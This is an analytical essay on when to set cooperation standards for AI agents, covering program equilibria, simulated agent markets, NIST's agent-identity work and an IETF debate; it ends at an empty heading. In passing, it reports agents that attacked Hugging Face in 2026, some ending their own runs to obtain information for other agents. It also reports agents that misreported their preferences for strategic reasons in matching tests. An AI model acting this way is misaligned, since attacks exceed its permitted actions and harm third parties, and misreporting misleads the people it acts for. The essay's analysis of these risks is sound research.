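# When to set cooperation standards for AI agents: before their behaviour is understood, or after practice has settled

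## The timing problem and the standards it concerns

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in many steps on behalf of a person or an organisation. Companies usually build them around a large language model and use them to compare suppliers, book travel or write and test code. Agents from different makers also deal with one another. A retailer's purchasing agent may ask a manufacturer's sales agent for a price, then pass the delivery to a logistics firm's agent. The agents need shared rules to identify one another, delegate, bargain and keep commitments. A *cooperation standard* is a shared rule for how independently built agents deal with one another.

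Cooperation standards for AI agents could be set now, while little is known about how capable agents behave towards each other. After years of use much more would be known, but developers would have written software around whatever practice had grown up, and some firms would be earning money from it. The three options are to set the standards early, to wait until practice has settled, or to set them early in a form that people can easily correct.

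### Collingridge's dilemma

The timing problem is older than AI agents. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its best-known form in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has, or will have, harmful effects and are able to change it to avoid them. Collingridge argued that people seldom meet both conditions at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify intervening. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

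His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, the effects of lead in petrol or dependence on a fuel that runs out. Decades later, when everyone could see these effects, hardly anyone could do much about them. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, give social media as a more recent example, where research on mental health and democracy has lagged behind a product that billions of people already use.

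The early half of the argument is stronger than the usual point that forecasts are unreliable. Someone deciding under risk can list the possible outcomes and assign a probability to each. Collingridge thought that people deciding about a new technology usually cannot even list the outcomes. Nobody in 1908 had considered smog from traffic, even as an unlikely outcome.

The late half of the dilemma rests on *entrenchment*, in which growing switching costs and vested interests make a practice hard to change. Collingridge traced it mainly to interdependence: other technologies grow up around the one in question, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out other obstacles he described that later writers tend to skip. Competition can lead rivals to keep improving the same design without exploring others. Experts with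 a stake in a design can shield it from criticism. Large, capital-intensive projects with long lead times are also slow to reverse. A software standard needs far less capital than a nuclear power station, so scale probably matters less for agents than for Collingridge's own cases, though competition between vendors may matter more.

Both halves of the timing problem have a common cause. A young technology is still changing, and as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, its effects become evident only as firms put it into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those same steps make it hard to change, so anyone who waits to learn its effects will usually have lost some of the chance to change it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that AI makes the problem worse, because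 developers deploy it continuously in critical settings where people may recognise a harm only after it has become serious.

Croy objects that the dilemma leaves out most real cases. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, yet people could forecast its consequences much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Knowledge of a technology's consequences comes in degrees, and one may add that the difficulty of changing the technology does too. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma more useful, since one can then ask of any technology how much people can learn before wide use and how quickly wide use makes it hard to change. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, but whether that is good advice for agents depends partly on the answers to those two questions.

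### Message protocols and conduct rules

A cooperation standard has two layers. A *message protocol* fixes how agents find, identify and address each other. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for instance, an agent publishes a short machine-readable card with its name, its address and the tasks it can do. A *conduct rule* fixes how agents should behave once they are in contact, including when to cooperate, how to split a gain and which commitments to honour. An example is "Cooperate only with an agent that you can show will cooperate with you."

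Two agents can share a message protocol and still follow incompatible conduct rules, just as two merchants can speak the same language but disagree about whether a handshake is binding. Engineers notice when message protocols clash, because a message fails to arrive or the receiving software cannot parse it. A clash between conduct rules is harder to detect because each agent does what its maker intended and no error appears in any log, even though the parties end up worse off than they could have been.

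### Two sound rules that fail together

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the simplest setting in which to see this. Two players each choose, once, to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets more by defecting (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Two players who each care only about their own payoff will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

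Suppose each player submits a computer program instead of a move, and each program can read the others' code before choosing a move. For this game, Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the concept of a program equilibrium in *Program Equilibrium*. It is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

Program A compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit A, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, A defects and that player gets at most 1. Two copies of A therefore form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to a 1984 paper.

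Program B comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). It searches for a formal proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. Provided that the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit B by defecting while B cooperates. It is harder to see what happens when B meets another B, because each seems to need a proof about the other first.

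Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, solves this problem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so each would cooperate and S would be true. The system can prove that conditional from the two programs' code alone. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove S, so both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. A program that has to finish must cap the length of the proofs it searches, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier result that the argument still holds if the cap is high enough.

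When A meets B, A defects because their texts differ. B searches for a proof that A will cooperate. Because A defects, a sound proof system contains no such proof, and B defects too.

| | Other player runs A | Other player runs B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player runs A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Player runs B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Neither program has a bug, and each cooperates fully when paired with the same program. Each player loses 2 points solely because one program is paired with the other.

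In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) confirms that A fails to cooperate with each of four more flexible programs, including B. He also proves that those four cooperate with one another in every pairing, although their inventors took rather different approaches. This gives some hope that well-designed rules will be compatible without a committee to coordinate them, but the proof holds only under a certain condition.

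The condition matters because two teams that agree on everything except one number can lose most of the benefit of cooperation, as two of the four programs show. A "grounded" program cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the other program would do to it. A "prudent" program cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector with at least some probability θ. If ε is 0.1, the grounded program defects against an unconditional defector 90 per cent of the time. If the prudent program's maker chose a θ of 0.9, the two cooperate and get 3 each. If the maker chose 0.95, the prudent program defects, and with the payoffs above it averages 1.4 while its partner averages 0.9.

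Tennenholtz's second theorem raises a different difficulty. It shows that any feasible outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents (here, 1). For example, two matching programs could have player one always cooperate and player two cooperate half the time, with each program defecting if the other player submits anything else. The expected payoffs are 1.5 and 4. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, so this unequal bargain is as stable as the equal one. Reading each other's code lets agents cooperate but doesn't determine the terms, and a conduct rule that does will favour some parties over others.

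### What nobody knows in advance

These results hold for short programs in a simplified setting. Whether they carry over to the agents that companies will deploy depends on facts about those agents, and Collingridge argued that such facts are hard to learn before a technology is widely used.

Tennenholtz's players write programs in an agreed language and submit them to a shared computer, which runs them, so the players know that the code they see is the code that runs. Two companies whose agents run on separate servers have no such guarantee, because either could publish one program and run another, or change its program after publishing it. Some hardware can attest to which software a machine has loaded, but it is unclear whether competing firms will accept such attestations, or whether their agents will be able to rely on them in ordinary commerce.

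Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, because in practice one agent may only be able to query another and look at the answers, or may know little more than which company or model family the other comes from. They therefore replace the opponent's code with a belief, a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be running. When the belief identifies the true program with certainty, the results for full transparency hold. When it carries no information, each player simply chooses a move, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Between those extremes, more transparency sustained more cooperation in their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. The experiments used formal programs, so they show the direction of the effect, but nobody knows how much commercial agents will be able to see of each other.

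Even if an agent could verify the other's code, an agent built on a language model has little code to read. A fairly short program feeds written instructions and the conversation so far to a network of billions of numerical weights. Program A needs a definition of "exact copy", and it is unclear what would count as an exact copy of such an agent. Two agents that run the same model under different instructions may behave differently. Even a single agent may answer the same message in different ways, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Program B needs proofs about behaviour, and nobody has a practical method for proving from a large language model's weights that it will cooperate in a given situation.

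The grounded program avoids both requirements because it runs the other program and copies what that program does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this makes it usable against programs that are hard to interpret. When two grounded programs meet, however, each simulation may start another, and the chain runs to an average of 1/ε programs, or ten when ε is 0.1. With three players and the same ε, a naive version in which each program simulates both of the others starts an average of 1.8 new simulations for every one it runs, so the expected total grows without limit. The method also requires each firm to let its counterpart run a working copy of its agent, which many firms would presumably refuse.

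Agents built on language models may also turn out not to behave like the self-interested players of the textbook at all. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Some of those agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looks irrational for each agent individually. A few incidents are not enough to support a theory, but if many agents cooperate too readily, a conduct rule designed to coax cooperation out of reluctant players would be solving the wrong problem. Research on learned behaviour in program games was thin until recently. In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reported only one known published work that brought machine learning into the subject.

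### How a practice becomes hard to change

The two programs also help explain what it means for practice to settle. Suppose agents meet at random, and a share *p* of them run program A while the rest run B. An agent running A averages 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* per meeting, and one running B averages 3 − 2*p*. Program A does better when *p* is above one half, and B does better when it is below. A developer who joins late therefore does best to copy the majority, whichever program that is.

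A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to, whether or not anyone decided on it. The usual example is the side of the road on which people drive. If A spreads until nearly everyone runs it and no standards body has voted on it, A is a *de facto standard*, one that prevails through adoption. The *compatibility benefit* is what each party gains from using the same standard as the others, here 2 points per meeting.

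A *switching cost* is what a party pays to leave one standard for another. For a firm with agents in service, this includes new code, fresh tests and renegotiated contracts. The firm also loses the benefit of compatibility until its partners switch too. When nine in ten agents run A, an agent running A averages 2.8 points per meeting and one running B averages 1.2, so a firm that moves to B alone loses 1.6 points per meeting in addition to its switching cost. Even if every firm agrees that B is the better rule, each may reasonably decline to switch first.

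Over time, other software comes to depend on A, staff learn its quirks, and firms that sell tools for it gain a reason to defend it. How strong this entrenchment becomes depends partly on the initial choice. Barasz and colleagues observe that two versions of A will defect against each other even if they differ only in how they were encoded. A developer can patch this by giving the program a list of approved partners, but somebody must then maintain the list and make sure that everyone on it cooperates in return. Program B recognises versions of itself in other programming languages, so firms that had settled on it could repair their software one agent at a time, as long as the new versions kept the same proof-based logic. With A, firms would have to replace every copy on the same day or accept payoffs of 1 between old and new copies until the last owner had switched.

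## The case for setting standards early, and what delay costs

If practice becomes hard to change in this way, the obvious course is to agree on the rules before it does. Several groups of researchers have argued for something close to this since 2020, and in 2026 a US government agency began to act on it. The researchers' case rests partly on the difficulty of changing settled practice, but delay would do harm even if practice stayed easy to change. Agents without shared rules miss deals they could have made, and some of the deals they do make go badly. Agreement may also get harder with time, because firms have reason to accept a fair rule while they don't know which rule favours them, but will hold out for the one that does once they know.

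### Who argues for acting early

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, wanted AI researchers to spend less effort on games such as chess, where one side can gain only if the other loses, and more on situations where both can gain. All else equal, they wrote, "earlier is better in cooperation research", because cooperation relies on norms, protocols and institutions with a long history. They did not want to "unintentionally lock in sub-optimal equilibria" as AI systems spread through society. Their claim is about research, though, so someone could accept it and fund the research at once but still wait ten years to choose a standard.

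*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a case for early standards. Most safety research tries to improve the agent itself. The paper argues that agents will also need systems outside themselves, just as roads need traffic lights as well as trained drivers. These systems would tie an agent's actions to a person or company, shape its dealings with others, and detect and undo harm. One of the paper's historical parallels is HTTPS, the protocol that protects traffic between a browser and a website. HTTPS made online payment secure enough to support a market worth trillions of dollars.

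Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, doubt that developers will supply all of this unprompted. A developer earns money from a message protocol that makes its agents more useful but gains much less from a system for reporting incidents, so governments may have to support such reporting systems. Hammond and colleagues also complain that companies develop and test AI systems "in isolation" although those systems will soon interact.

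Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva make the most urgent case for early standards in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They warn that the window for ensuring responsible deployment "may soon close", and that adding safeguards to a technology already in wide use is "often costly and cumbersome". They call for a "social contract" for AI agents, meaning behavioural norms that guide and limit how agents treat one another. They want these norms as well as message protocols, and want people to start deciding on them now.

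Statements from 2026 are, if anything, stronger. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) calls the question of agent infrastructure "a civilisational necessity" if a forecast of up to trillions of agents by 2036 proves right. The paper comes from Agentverse, an AI agent platform that stands to gain if readers accept this claim. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for negotiating agents, reports that companies are already deploying automated negotiators at scale. It calls for more study of manipulation and fairness before anyone puts such agents into production.

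These sources are less independent than they look. Chan is the second author of Hammond's report, and three of Dafoe's co-authors on the 2020 paper also worked on it. The Cooperative AI Foundation published that report and funded the SIPRI essay. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and each argument against delay is worth testing separately.

### Gains that agents forgo

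Opportunities for joint gain are common. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the 144 simplest games, in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority, the players have at least some interest in common. This count doesn't show how often each game arises in practice, so their examples are probably stronger evidence. A self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic depends on another car to make room, which the other car will do only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in the lane. Cars of different brands could drive in close convoy if their software could coordinate precisely enough.

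Chan and colleagues describe devices that would help with such commitments. In an assurance contract, which the fundraising site Kickstarter uses, each person pledges money on condition that the pledges reach a target, so nobody risks paying for a project that fails because others stayed out. Agents could use such contracts to fund shared projects, or to agree to refrain from something risky as long as the others do too. All the agents would have to recognise the same contract, so they would need a common standard.

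However, most of this may not need a formal standard. Private companies already sell escrow services, and an agent can write a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes a payment when certain conditions hold. Chan and colleagues see a market incentive to build more such devices. The main limit they find is that a blockchain cannot check facts about the physical world, such as the condition of a building, without a reliable digital source. An early standard for agents would not remove this limit. Waiting would lose only the gains that private services fail to deliver in the meantime.

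The loss also depends on how many dealings take place during the delay. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* cites a projection that the number of agents will grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2036. Suppose that the number grows a hundredfold at a steady rate, about 58 per cent a year, that dealings grow in step with it, and that a shared rule adds the same value to each dealing. A two-year delay would then lose about 1.5 per cent of the decade's gains, because only that share of the dealings would fall in the first two years. If agents multiplied only tenfold, the delay would lose about 6.5 per cent.

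The projection is speculative, and the assumption of equal gains is crude. Still, faster growth makes the early years matter less. People who expect agents to become very numerous should worry less about gains lost in the next year or two and more about having a good standard ready by then. Lost gains are therefore a weak reason to set a standard before agents are widely used, unless starting late also means a worse standard for years afterwards, which is the entrenchment argument again.

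### What happens when agents trade without agreed conduct

A single bad episode can do a great deal of damage even when there are few agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which language-model agents trade on behalf of invented customers and businesses. The agents could talk to each other perfectly well but had no common rules of conduct.

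A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches a catalogue, questions the agents of several restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. At first it does not know which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses' agents do not know the customer's budget. Every agent connects to the same server and has the same five actions: search, send a text message, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. The agents therefore share a complete message protocol, but it leaves them to decide how many offers to compare and how long to wait for them.

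With ideal search, the best models came close to maximizing customers' benefit. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also had a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by spending on faster replies than on better food. If its rivals did the same, customers would end up paying for the spending on speed.

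A shared rule could stop agents from favouring the first offer they receive. For example, the market might hold all offers for ten seconds and then present them together in random order. But the maker of a buying agent could achieve much the same alone by having its agent wait for more offers, and would have a commercial reason to do so. The bias is therefore stronger evidence that an unregulated market causes harm than that only a standard can remove it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may choose more carefully.

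Hammond and colleagues ran a smaller experiment comparing agents with and without ingrained rules, and the result poses a problem for both sides of the debate. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Drivers were to pull over for an emergency vehicle to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian rules. Another model turned pictures of road scenes into text, and the two trained models then chose what to do. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

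As with programs A and B, the failures came from using two sensible conventions at once. The untrained models did far better, perhaps because they shared the habits of a single base model. The experiment supports agreeing on one rule before different groups train their agents on different ones. It doesn't support the idea that any rule is better than none, since an early standard adopted by only half the market could cause the same failures.

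Hammond and colleagues also expect failures of this sort, where the agents share a goal, to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They are less hopeful about agents whose interests conflict, because greater ability may make outcomes worse in those cases. If they are right, some of the interim harm will go away without any standard, but greater ability alone will not stop a seller's agent from overcharging.

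Human markets give some idea of how much rules can matter in that case. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated agents with the people in a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. In that experiment, as often happens with car repairs, sellers knew whether a customer needed a cheap or an expensive remedy, but the customer did not. The table below gives the human results.

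| Market with competing sellers | Sellers gave the cheap remedy when the customer needed the expensive one | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No further rules | 73% | 13% |
| Sellers have reputations | 64% | 14% |
| Customers can verify which remedy they got | 53% | 34% |
| Both | 36% | 46% |

Reputation alone had almost no effect, but it helped a good deal once customers could verify what they had received. A cooperation standard that recorded what an agent delivered, and which firm stood behind it, would provide both reputation and verification. The participants were people playing for small sums, so we can't assume that agents would respond in the same proportions. Even so, this result is probably the best quantitative reason to think that dealings without verification produce much less than they could.

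### Harm outside the laboratory

Evidence from real use is thinner. The SIPRI essay points to the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about $1 trillion of value disappeared from the US stock market within 15 minutes, though most of it came back the same day. Hammond and colleagues mention a simple remedy, circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. An exchange can impose them on everyone who trades there, but agents that deal with each other across the open internet have no exchange, so their makers would have to agree on a safeguard among themselves.

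So far there is little solid evidence either way about deliberate exploitation between agents. *From Chats to Markets* reports that current models resisted obvious attempts to exploit a contract, but it recommends more systematic work on attackers who adapt. Apart from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which all the agents came from one developer, the clearest problem in current practice is a mundane one involving passwords.

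People often let an agent log in with their credentials. If the agent then makes a payment or opens a medical record, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned about this in a post on 27 August 2026. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, NIST thinks early deployments tend to put function and speed ahead of security. It also thinks asking a person to approve each step offers less protection than it seems to, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

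This risk already exists, although nobody has put a figure on the resulting losses. Addressing it requires a shared rule, because a bank can treat an agent differently from its owner only if the agent identifies itself in a form the bank recognises.

### Eight months of standard-setting

Another argument for starting early is that standards take a long time to write. NIST's work on agents allows a partial check of this, because its stages have dates. The work began in early February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper for a possible project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST used the paper to ask industry and government how to identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision.

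On 17 February NIST launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* said that without reliable and interoperable agents, innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The initiative has three strands: support for industry-led standards and US influence in international standards bodies, support for open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

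The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. Six months later, in August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies still had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

On 27 October, Booth (2026) set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should step in when the stakes rise. A mechanism separate from the agent's own reasoning should decide what the agent may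 do, and a log the agent cannot alter should record what it did.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of these principles. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with worked examples. In the 252 days after the initiative launched, the agency went from asking questions to publishing principles, but it had not yet issued detailed guidance.

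The principles also cover only part of what a cooperation standard needs. They deal with identity, permission and records, but not with how agents should split a gain or which promises they should keep. *Shaping the future of AI security*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the concept paper, notes that the project did not aim to manage access by outside agents from untrusted sources, though later rounds might. A cooperation standard would matter most between agents that do not already trust each other.

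### Setting that interval against the growth of agents' abilities

Agents improved considerably over those 252 days. The SIPRI essay cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, task length would have grown by a factor of 2.3 between the launch of the initiative and the ten principles. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives about four months, which implies growth by a factor of roughly four. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, gives 89 days since 2024, which implies a factor of seven. All three growth factors are extrapolations.

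On any of these estimates, agents will be more capable when a standard is published than when drafting began. That won't necessarily make the standard out of date. A rule that permissions should expire suits an agent that works for ten hours at least as well as one that works for one hour. A rule about bargaining might become outdated much faster, since a more capable agent may find gaps in it, but the length of the software tasks an agent can complete is weak evidence of how it bargains.

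The 252-day interval is also a poor measure of how long a standard takes to develop. NIST has not finished, and it started with existing work. The candidates it listed in February include OAuth, an established standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another without knowing the password. The interval includes no negotiation over whose rule to adopt, which may take longest when the standard governs how to divide money.

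Because standards take a long time to write, there is reason to start work early, but not necessarily to fix their content early. If a standard takes three years to write and the market will need it in 2030, work has to begin by 2027. The drafters can spend much of that time learning, as NIST did when it collected its 600 responses, and settle the difficult clauses last.

Private companies can move faster than public bodies. Bansal and colleagues list several protocols from 2024 and 2025, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Google's and IBM's protocols for messages between agents. Google also developed a payment protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. A public body that starts late may therefore be able to choose only among products already in use. This seems a better reason to start early than any doubling time,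 though how good a reason it is depends on how hard those products are to displace.

Late standards can also delay a law. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. Firms expected to use European technical standards to show that they complied, but the standards bodies had not finished them, and the European Commission gave this as a main reason for allowing more time. The EU has now moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). People assessed by these systems will wait at least 16 months longer for protection. The episode supports starting work on standards well before a law depends on them. It also shows the limits of haste, because the standards were not ready in time even though lawmakers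 had set a firm date in 2024.

### Urgency does not supply knowledge

The main objection to setting standards early is that a good reason to hurry doesn't show which rule to adopt. If nobody knows how capable AI agents will behave, a committee that meets sooner will only guess sooner. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to change later. The harms of delay described so far concern only the second difficulty.

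*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) concludes that markets of language-model agents need matching mechanisms to avoid failure, which supports the case for rules. A matching mechanism takes each participant's ranking of options, such as jobs or school places, and determines who gets what. Some mechanisms worked less well than the theory allows because certain agents seemed not to understand the procedure or misreported their preferences for strategic reasons. A guess about which rules will work can therefore be wrong even when good theory supports it.

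One of these was top trading cycles. In its simplest form, each participant starts with one item and points to the owner of the item it wants most. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, everyone in it trades and leaves, and the rest point again. Economists have proved that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want under this rule. A committee that relied on the proof alone would have chosen a procedure that some agents could not follow. According to the study, the results may change with the model, its settings and the wording of its instructions, so even a committee that tested the rule on this year's agents could be wrong about next year's.

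Supporters of early action fairly reply that some problems do not depend on how future agents behave. In its August post, NIST described many of the weaknesses in agents' identity systems as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Whether an agent bargains generously or ruthlessly, anyone who deals with it will want to know who is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing what to build first. They argue that tools for interrupting an agent or undoing its actions are useful at once, even if few firms adopt them. Tools for making complex commitments become most useful when agents can negotiate complex agreements, and work on infrastructure for distant abilities "could be delayed".

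Setting message protocols early can also help people learn how agents behave. The SIPRI essay observes that no existing framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents behave towards other companies' agents, and proposes neutral test environments where they could. Such tests need agents that can already exchange messages. Bansal and colleagues could measure the bias towards first offers only because every agent in their market used the same five actions. Early message protocols would therefore reduce some of the ignorance that makes it risky to set conduct standards.

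That reply is convincing for identity and message formats, but much less convincing for rules on when to cooperate, how to share a gain or which commitments to honour. The people who want those rules soon have not yet said what the rules should be. The SIPRI essay calls for a social contract between agents and describes writing one as "no small task", but proposes no terms.

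## The case for waiting, and how early standards have fared

People who would rather wait say the terms are missing because nobody yet knows enough to write them. They would let firms try different rules, see which ones work between real agents, and standardize afterwards. Even a fast and well-informed committee, they argue, would lack some knowledge that comes only from use, and if it chose badly, its official backing could make the mistake harder to undo.

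### Rules that nobody decided on

Large groups often share rules that no authority set. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a telephone call that breaks off. Both people want to resume it, and it hardly matters who rings back as long as only one does. Once people notice that the original caller usually rings back, that becomes the convention. The economist Robert Sugden applied similar reasoning to property in *Spontaneous Order* (1989), which opens with an unwritten rule from a Yorkshire fishing village. After a storm, whoever first reached a stretch of shore could gather the driftwood into piles, and two stones on top marked a pile as taken.

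Sugden's case is more encouraging for agents because the villagers' interests conflicted. Each wanted the others' wood, yet they ended up with a rule about who got what, which is the kind of conflict a conduct rule has to resolve. Agents also deal with each other far more often than villagers gather driftwood, so they might settle on a rule much faster. But the villagers could all see what happened on the beach, while a firm sees only its own agents' dealings, so a rule that works well between two firms may stay unknown to everyone else.

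The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has long preferred to see working software before it approves a specification. According to *The AIETF arrives, and not a moment too soon*, a post about the IETF's work on AI crawlers, the organisation tries to act after working software exists but before a bad de facto standard has won. For example, Google first made QUIC, a protocol that carries web traffic, a success by itself, and the protocol then went through years of standardization and significant redesign, according to *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026).

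The OSI network protocols are a well-known example of standards that were set before practice and failed. International committees designed the full set in the 1980s, and from 1990 the US government required federal agencies to buy equipment that supported it. The internet instead grew up on the rival TCP/IP protocols, which engineers had already built, used and revised. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes TCP/IP's success to a faster, more open and more iterative way of setting standards. But it advises standards bodies to speed up, because corporate practice will otherwise fill the gap.

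Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made a broader case against early regulation in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should usually deal with problems as they appear. His argument is strongest against laws, which firms must follow. A voluntary message protocol restricts nobody until large customers or regulators start to require it.

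### A vote on agent protocols in July 2026

Few people argue in print that it is too soon to standardize agent protocols. *Position* (2025), which calls for common foundations now, describes and rejects the opposing view that "natural selection will eventually determine the best practices and standards." The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) is a better record of people who hold something like this view. It covers a meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026, where roughly 200 people considered whether the IETF should form a working group on communication between agents. The minutes are a draft that a co-chair compiled with an AI tool, so speakers' names are provisional.

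Stephen Farrell worried about authorization, the information that tells each system what an agent may do. He thought it would become very complicated as agents passed tasks along, and he had seen no proof of concept showing that software could handle it safely. He suggested the group wait for others to produce one and then decide which gaps to fill. Grace Rachmany said that what the proponents called fragmentation could equally be early experimentation. She also asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework.

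The chairs then asked for a show of hands, which was not binding.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

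Most people wanted a group even though they thought the draft described its task wrongly, so this was hardly a vote for delay. But 137 people offered to write or review documents, and only 42 offered to build what the documents describe. That is a poor sign in an organisation that values running code, although fewer people answered the question about building, which the chairs added during the session.

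One exchange shows how a design can change with use. The proponents wanted a new layer for sessions, which would keep track of a long task so that a traveller could, say, cancel the hotel but keep the flight. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that the next version of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) would remove sessions. Jonathan Rosenberg took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that agents need a separate protocol for them. He may be right, but the designers of a widely used protocol still changed their minds about a basic feature within two years of its release. If a standards body had approved the original design, the designers would have needed its agreement to remove the feature.

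### Which kinds of variety teach anything

At the same meeting, Suhas Nandakumar described a drawback of letting firms try different approaches, from an implementer's point of view. Dozens of agent frameworks each carry messages in their own way, so developers must write custom code to connect them. Linking every pair of 30 frameworks takes 435 separate connections, while a common standard would require only 30, one for each framework.

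Some variety is worth having despite this drawback. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) mainly addresses which agent can handle a task, while IBM's Agent Communication Protocol mainly addresses how agents exchange structured messages. Standardizing either approach first might have meant neglecting the other problem. According to a post on the IETF blog, there is little need to standardize communication between people and agents, because it varies so much with the particular agent, but communication between agents will probably need standards.

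Some variety teaches very little. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, complain that leading companies and developers keep duplicating one another's work. If thirty firms invent thirty ways to package the same message, nobody learns much from the thirtieth about what agents need. People could learn a lot from thirty rules for splitting a gain, because nobody knows which of them capable agents would accept or try to exploit. The case for letting firms experiment before setting standards is therefore much stronger for conduct rules than for message formats. It also assumes that somebody collects and compares the results, and firms may prefer to keep their bargaining methods secret.

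### What an early choice can freeze

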